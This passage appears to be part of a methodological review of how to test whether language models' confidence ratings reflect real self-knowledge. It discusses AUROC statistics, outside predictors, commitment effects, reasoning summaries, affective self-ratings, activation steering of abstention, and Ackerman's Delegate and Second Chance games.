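Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.70, and an outside predictor that reads only the questions has an AUROC of 0.68. The difference of 0.02 seems to reflect the model's self-knowledge rather than how hard the questions look.

The difference could easily be due to chance. With 600 right and 400 wrong answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016. Both scores are computed on the same answers, so their errors partly cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. It would take around 2,600 questions to distinguish a difference of 0.02 from chance.

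Even an exact difference of 0.02 wouldn't measure self-knowledge, because it doesn't show whether the two scores contain the same information. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each score has only two values, high and low, and call a low value a warning. The self-report gives a warning on 240 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones, which makes its AUROC 0.70. The outside predictor gives a warning on 224 wrong answers and 120 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. The warnings could overlap almost completely or be largely independent:

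| Warning from | Overlapping: wrong | Overlapping: right | Independent: wrong | Independent: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 224 | 120 | 134 | 24 |
| Self-report only | 16 | 0 | 106 | 96 |
| Outside predictor only | 0 | 0 | 90 | 96 |
| Neither | 160 | 480 | 70 | 384 |

Ranking the answers by the number of warnings gives a combined AUROC of 0.70 if the warnings overlap and 0.78 if they are independent. In the first case, the self-report adds almost nothing to what an outsider could see, but in the second it adds a great deal, although the separate AUROCs are the same in both. The self-report could add a great deal even if it had the lower AUROC of the two.

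*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a combined test of this kind on two tasks modeled on perception research. The difficulty of each trial was known because it depended on stimulus strength. Confidence came from the model's raw scores for the possible answers.

| AUROC | Stimulus strength | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
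| Categorizing shapes | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 |

On the shape task, confidence was a much weaker predictor than difficulty (0.815 versus 0.908), but adding it to difficulty still raised the score by 0.014, which is well beyond chance with 14,520 trials. The two separate scores alone do not reveal this contribution.

In the hypothetical example, a combined score of 0.78 would show that the rating contains information this particular predictor lacks, but a better predictor might have it too. Question embeddings can fail to capture a trick in the wording that the answering model detects, and another capable model might also detect it. The result would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge if the rating still added information when the predictor was an equally capable model given both the question and the answer. If the rating added nothing, it might still come from inside the answering model,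 but the user could have obtained the same information elsewhere.

The comparison should also account for training, because the outside predictors above learned from thousands of marked answers, while an ordinary confidence probe uses none. An experimenter can test both on a new kind of question, where the predictor can't rely on what it learned about the old kind.

### Commitment to the chosen answer

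A high rating might also reflect a model's tendency to stick with its answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this by adding a later decision. After the model answers and rates its answer, a new prompt shows it the answer and has it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rating prompt doesn't mention this choice.

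The experiment covered eight models, the smallest being Gemma 3 27B. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero. In the four models without written reasoning, numeric ratings were weak predictors of correctness, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68. Gemma 4 31B rated more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers at exactly 100, so saturation isn't limited to small models.

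A rating can predict whether a model withholds an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even if the rating is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates its answers 60, 70, 80 or 90, each rating is accurate, and the model withholds any answer rated below 75. The ratings then predict the decision perfectly, but they can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers rated 90 are wrong and some rated 60 are right.

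To get around this, the paper removes the part of the rating that token probability explains and examines the rest. For ratings in verbal categories, this remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49. The paper concludes that the rating contains a separate component of commitment and isn't just a noisy estimate of correctness.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. If the model makes its decision by comparing its confidence with a threshold, any error in that confidence also affects the decision. The remainder would then predict the decision and not correctness, even if both the rating and the decision came from an estimate of correctness with the same error. The analysis does show that part of the rating predicts the decision but has little to do with correctness, and that part is unhelpful to a user under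 either interpretation.

Changing the answer would be the more direct control, but the experiment doesn't do this. Evidence from small models is mixed. In Seo and colleagues' study, the ratings often barely depended on the answer, which suggests that the models were rating the question. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong answer, but only in cases selected for showing this difference.

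A lower rating for the substitute isn't enough to show commitment, since honest ratings should also be higher for the model's own answer than for any other. The size of the drop is more informative. On a question the model reliably answers correctly, honest ratings might be 97 for its own answer and 1 for the substitute, a drop of 96 points. On a question where its responses are split between two answers, they might be 50 and 45, a drop of 5. Honest ratings should therefore drop more when the model's own answer is right. A model that is merely biased toward its own answers might give them 95 and every substitute 60, a drop of 35 points each time. The experimenter can compute the AUROC of the drop, and a value near 0.5 would count against self-knowledge. Both answers should appear in the same turn of the conversation, because models tend to give overly high ratings to answers presented as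 their own.

### A summary of the written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, it can base its rating on its own text. If it has written "maybe London, or maybe Cambridge", any reader can tell that it is unsure. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this explanation in *Read Your Own Mind*, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They gave it 270 questions from five sets, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics, and forced it to reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

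Without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56. It rose to 0.72 with about 200 tokens of reasoning and to 0.851 with about 3,400. Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which never saw the final answer or the rating. It listed the answers mentioned in the text and chose the one it expected the other model to give. The entropy of that choice, used as the measure of doubt, had an AUROC of 0.841.

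Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible confidence and must first explore the possible answers in writing. The nearly equal AUROCs are weaker support for this than they seem, because the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.57. The measures often differed on which answers were doubtful, so each may contain information that the other lacks.

The prompt also told the model to reason about both its answer and its confidence. In the paper's example, the reasoning says that its "confidence is high". GPT-4o mini could therefore read the model's self-report in the text, and the experiment can't show whether that self-report came from the earlier reasoning or from inside the model. Deleting such remarks before passing the reasoning to GPT-4o mini would help separate the two.

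On questions that only required recalling a fact, the AUROC was 0.66 without any reasoning. This is modest, but it suggests that the model had some information about its accuracy before it wrote anything. The questions came from both easy and hard sets, so the score may partly reflect how hard each question looked.

Most of the small models in earlier sections gave a short answer followed by a number, so their ratings can't be summaries of written reasoning. That explanation applies to small reasoning models, such as the 8-billion-parameter model in Cacioli's saturation study, which tended to give lower ratings when its reasoning was longer.

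### A general habit of rating

A model may answer rating questions in a way that depends little on what it is rating. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined this in *Don't Ask*, using ratings of affective states, such as how happy the model is. They studied Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 7B. All but the 27-billion-parameter model are small. The "states" are patterns of activation associated with, for example, happy or sad writing, and the researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

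The experiment went as follows:

1. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user.
2. For each of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), Martorell and Bianchi built an activation classifier. They had the model answer neutral questions in two opposite moods and took the difference between the average activations.
3. After every turn, they asked for a rating, for example "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They left the question and the reply out of the later conversation.
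4. They compared the rating with the classifier's score over the model's previous message, before the question, and with its score at the point where the model was about to write the number.

They also checked the classifiers without using any ratings. When they pushed the activations toward one end of a classifier's scale, another model recognized the intended mood in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50% for guessing.

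The ratings were only weakly related to the states measured before the question. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the classifier scores fell. Where there was a clear positive association within turns, the score before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for the score after the question.

Asking the model to rate its state changed that state. Martorell and Bianchi compared the score just before the rating with the score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous message had an effect of the same size, so the change seems to come from being asked for a number, or from the abrupt change of subject, rather than from being asked about a feeling.

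### Ratings of the wrong state and the wrong person

If a happiness rating reflects happiness, it should follow the wellbeing classifier more closely than the classifiers for interest, focus or impulsivity. Ratings followed the matching classifier most closely in 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, while picking one of the four classifiers at random would give 8 on average. A more sensitive test, which shuffled the classifiers among the states, found that ratings followed the matching classifier slightly more closely than the others.

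Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how the user seemed to feel. The models' self-ratings were associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user (standardized associations of 0.27 to 0.38) as with their ratings of "the assistant", meaning the model itself (0.31 to 0.44).

Pushing the activations along the classifier's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the internal states can influence the rating. The rating is still a poor guide to any one of those states.

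Larger models did little better. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the association between the ratings and the state before the question didn't grow with size, and the ratings didn't become more specific to the right state. The disturbance caused by the question shrank slightly, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma, but most of it remained. Larger models were somewhat better at distinguishing themselves from the user.

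Martorell and Bianchi also found that more varied ratings still lacked specificity. When they took the most probable digit, as greedy decoding does, the entropy of the ratings was 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state, out of a maximum of 3.32 bits for ten digits. Weighting every digit by its probability raised the entropy to between 0.85 and 1.54 bits. It also made the ratings follow the classifier after the question more closely, raising the correlation for wellbeing from 0.35 to 0.44. All the main results above use these weighted ratings, so rounding to a few digits doesn't explain the lack of specificity.

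### How far the result applies to confidence

An experimenter can check a confidence rating against the answer key, but can compare a mood rating only with the classifier's output. The question and answer also stay in the prompt, so the model can evaluate them again when it writes a confidence rating. A disturbance of 3.1 standard deviations in a mood score therefore doesn't imply a similar loss of information about an answer. Kumaran and colleagues' copying experiment suggests that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B store an estimate of confidence before they are asked for a rating.

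The finding about specificity is more relevant because confidence probes use the same kind of question and many of the same models. A developer can adapt the control by asking the model to rate how likely a typical student is to answer the question correctly, or how long and formal its own answer is. If these ratings rise and fall with the model's stated confidence, that confidence may reflect general difficulty or a rating habit. A strong association with the student rating isn't conclusive, since questions that are hard for students are often hard for models too. As with the outside predictor, the developer can test whether stated confidence still predicts correctness among questions with the same student rating.

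Martorell and Bianchi used one wording, one scale from 0 to 9, and models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and they didn't let the models reason first. The score after the question may also partly represent the number the model is about to write, which would make its association with the rating weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

### Evidence that models act on their confidence

A model could have usable self-knowledge and still be bad at putting it into numbers. Behavioral tests replace the number with a choice, such as whether to answer or abstain.

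*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. The models first answered every question, then saw the same questions again with an option to abstain. In GPT-4o, the probability of the first answer predicted abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant information or features of the wording. Visible difficulty, as far as these measures capture it, therefore can't explain much of GPT-4o's behavior.

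The researchers then changed Gemma's activations along a direction associated with confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. The questions stayed the same, so this is causal evidence. But the researchers derived the direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain, so the direction may partly represent a preference for abstaining. In that case, some of the effect would be unsurprising.

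Abstaining when unsure also improved accuracy less than one might expect. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% on the full set. If its answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, which may have made the model decline more often than its uncertainty justified.

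### The Delegate Game and the Second Chance Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces two games that test self-knowledge without asking for a self-report. The idea comes from experiments with animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, the model and an imaginary teammate try to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt first shows how well the teammate did on earlier questions. For each new question, the model either answers or delegates to the teammate. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong in a separate test before the game.

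A model could also delegate whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the length of the question and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between delegating and having been wrong was statistically significant in many models but never above about 0.3. The correlation between delegating and the entropy of the model's answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Ackerman concludes that the models may have some ability to use an internal signal of confidence, but that its effect is fairly small and inconsistent across question sets.

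The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. Ackerman repeats a question, tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have said and avoid it. Because any change to the prompt can alter an answer, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, so the model scores 50%.

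A model could also change its answers by choosing at random or by picking an implausible option. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the games, measured how often the new answer was the one that had ranked second in the original test. GPT-4o chose it in 73.1% of its changes on factual questions and 43.5% on science questions. A random choice among the other three options would give 33%. In a conference poster with the same title as the paper, Ackerman (2026) reports that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both question sets that none of the simpler strategies could explain. This ability is different from knowing whether an answer is right, and the models that did best at one game weren't always the best at the other.

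Ackerman tested 17 frontier or near-frontier models. The sizes of several are unpublished, but none is known to have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and more recent models generally did better in the Delegate Game. These results show that some large models have limited self-knowledge, but the same can't be assumed of a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

The Delegate Game would be easy to run on a small model, but a poor score could have several causes. The prompt is long, and the model might fail to follow the rules or tend to answer rather than delegate. Ackerman's design includes a check, because a model that follows the rules should delegate more often when its teammate is better. Nearly all the large models did. If a small model doesn't, its failure to delegate the right questions is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.
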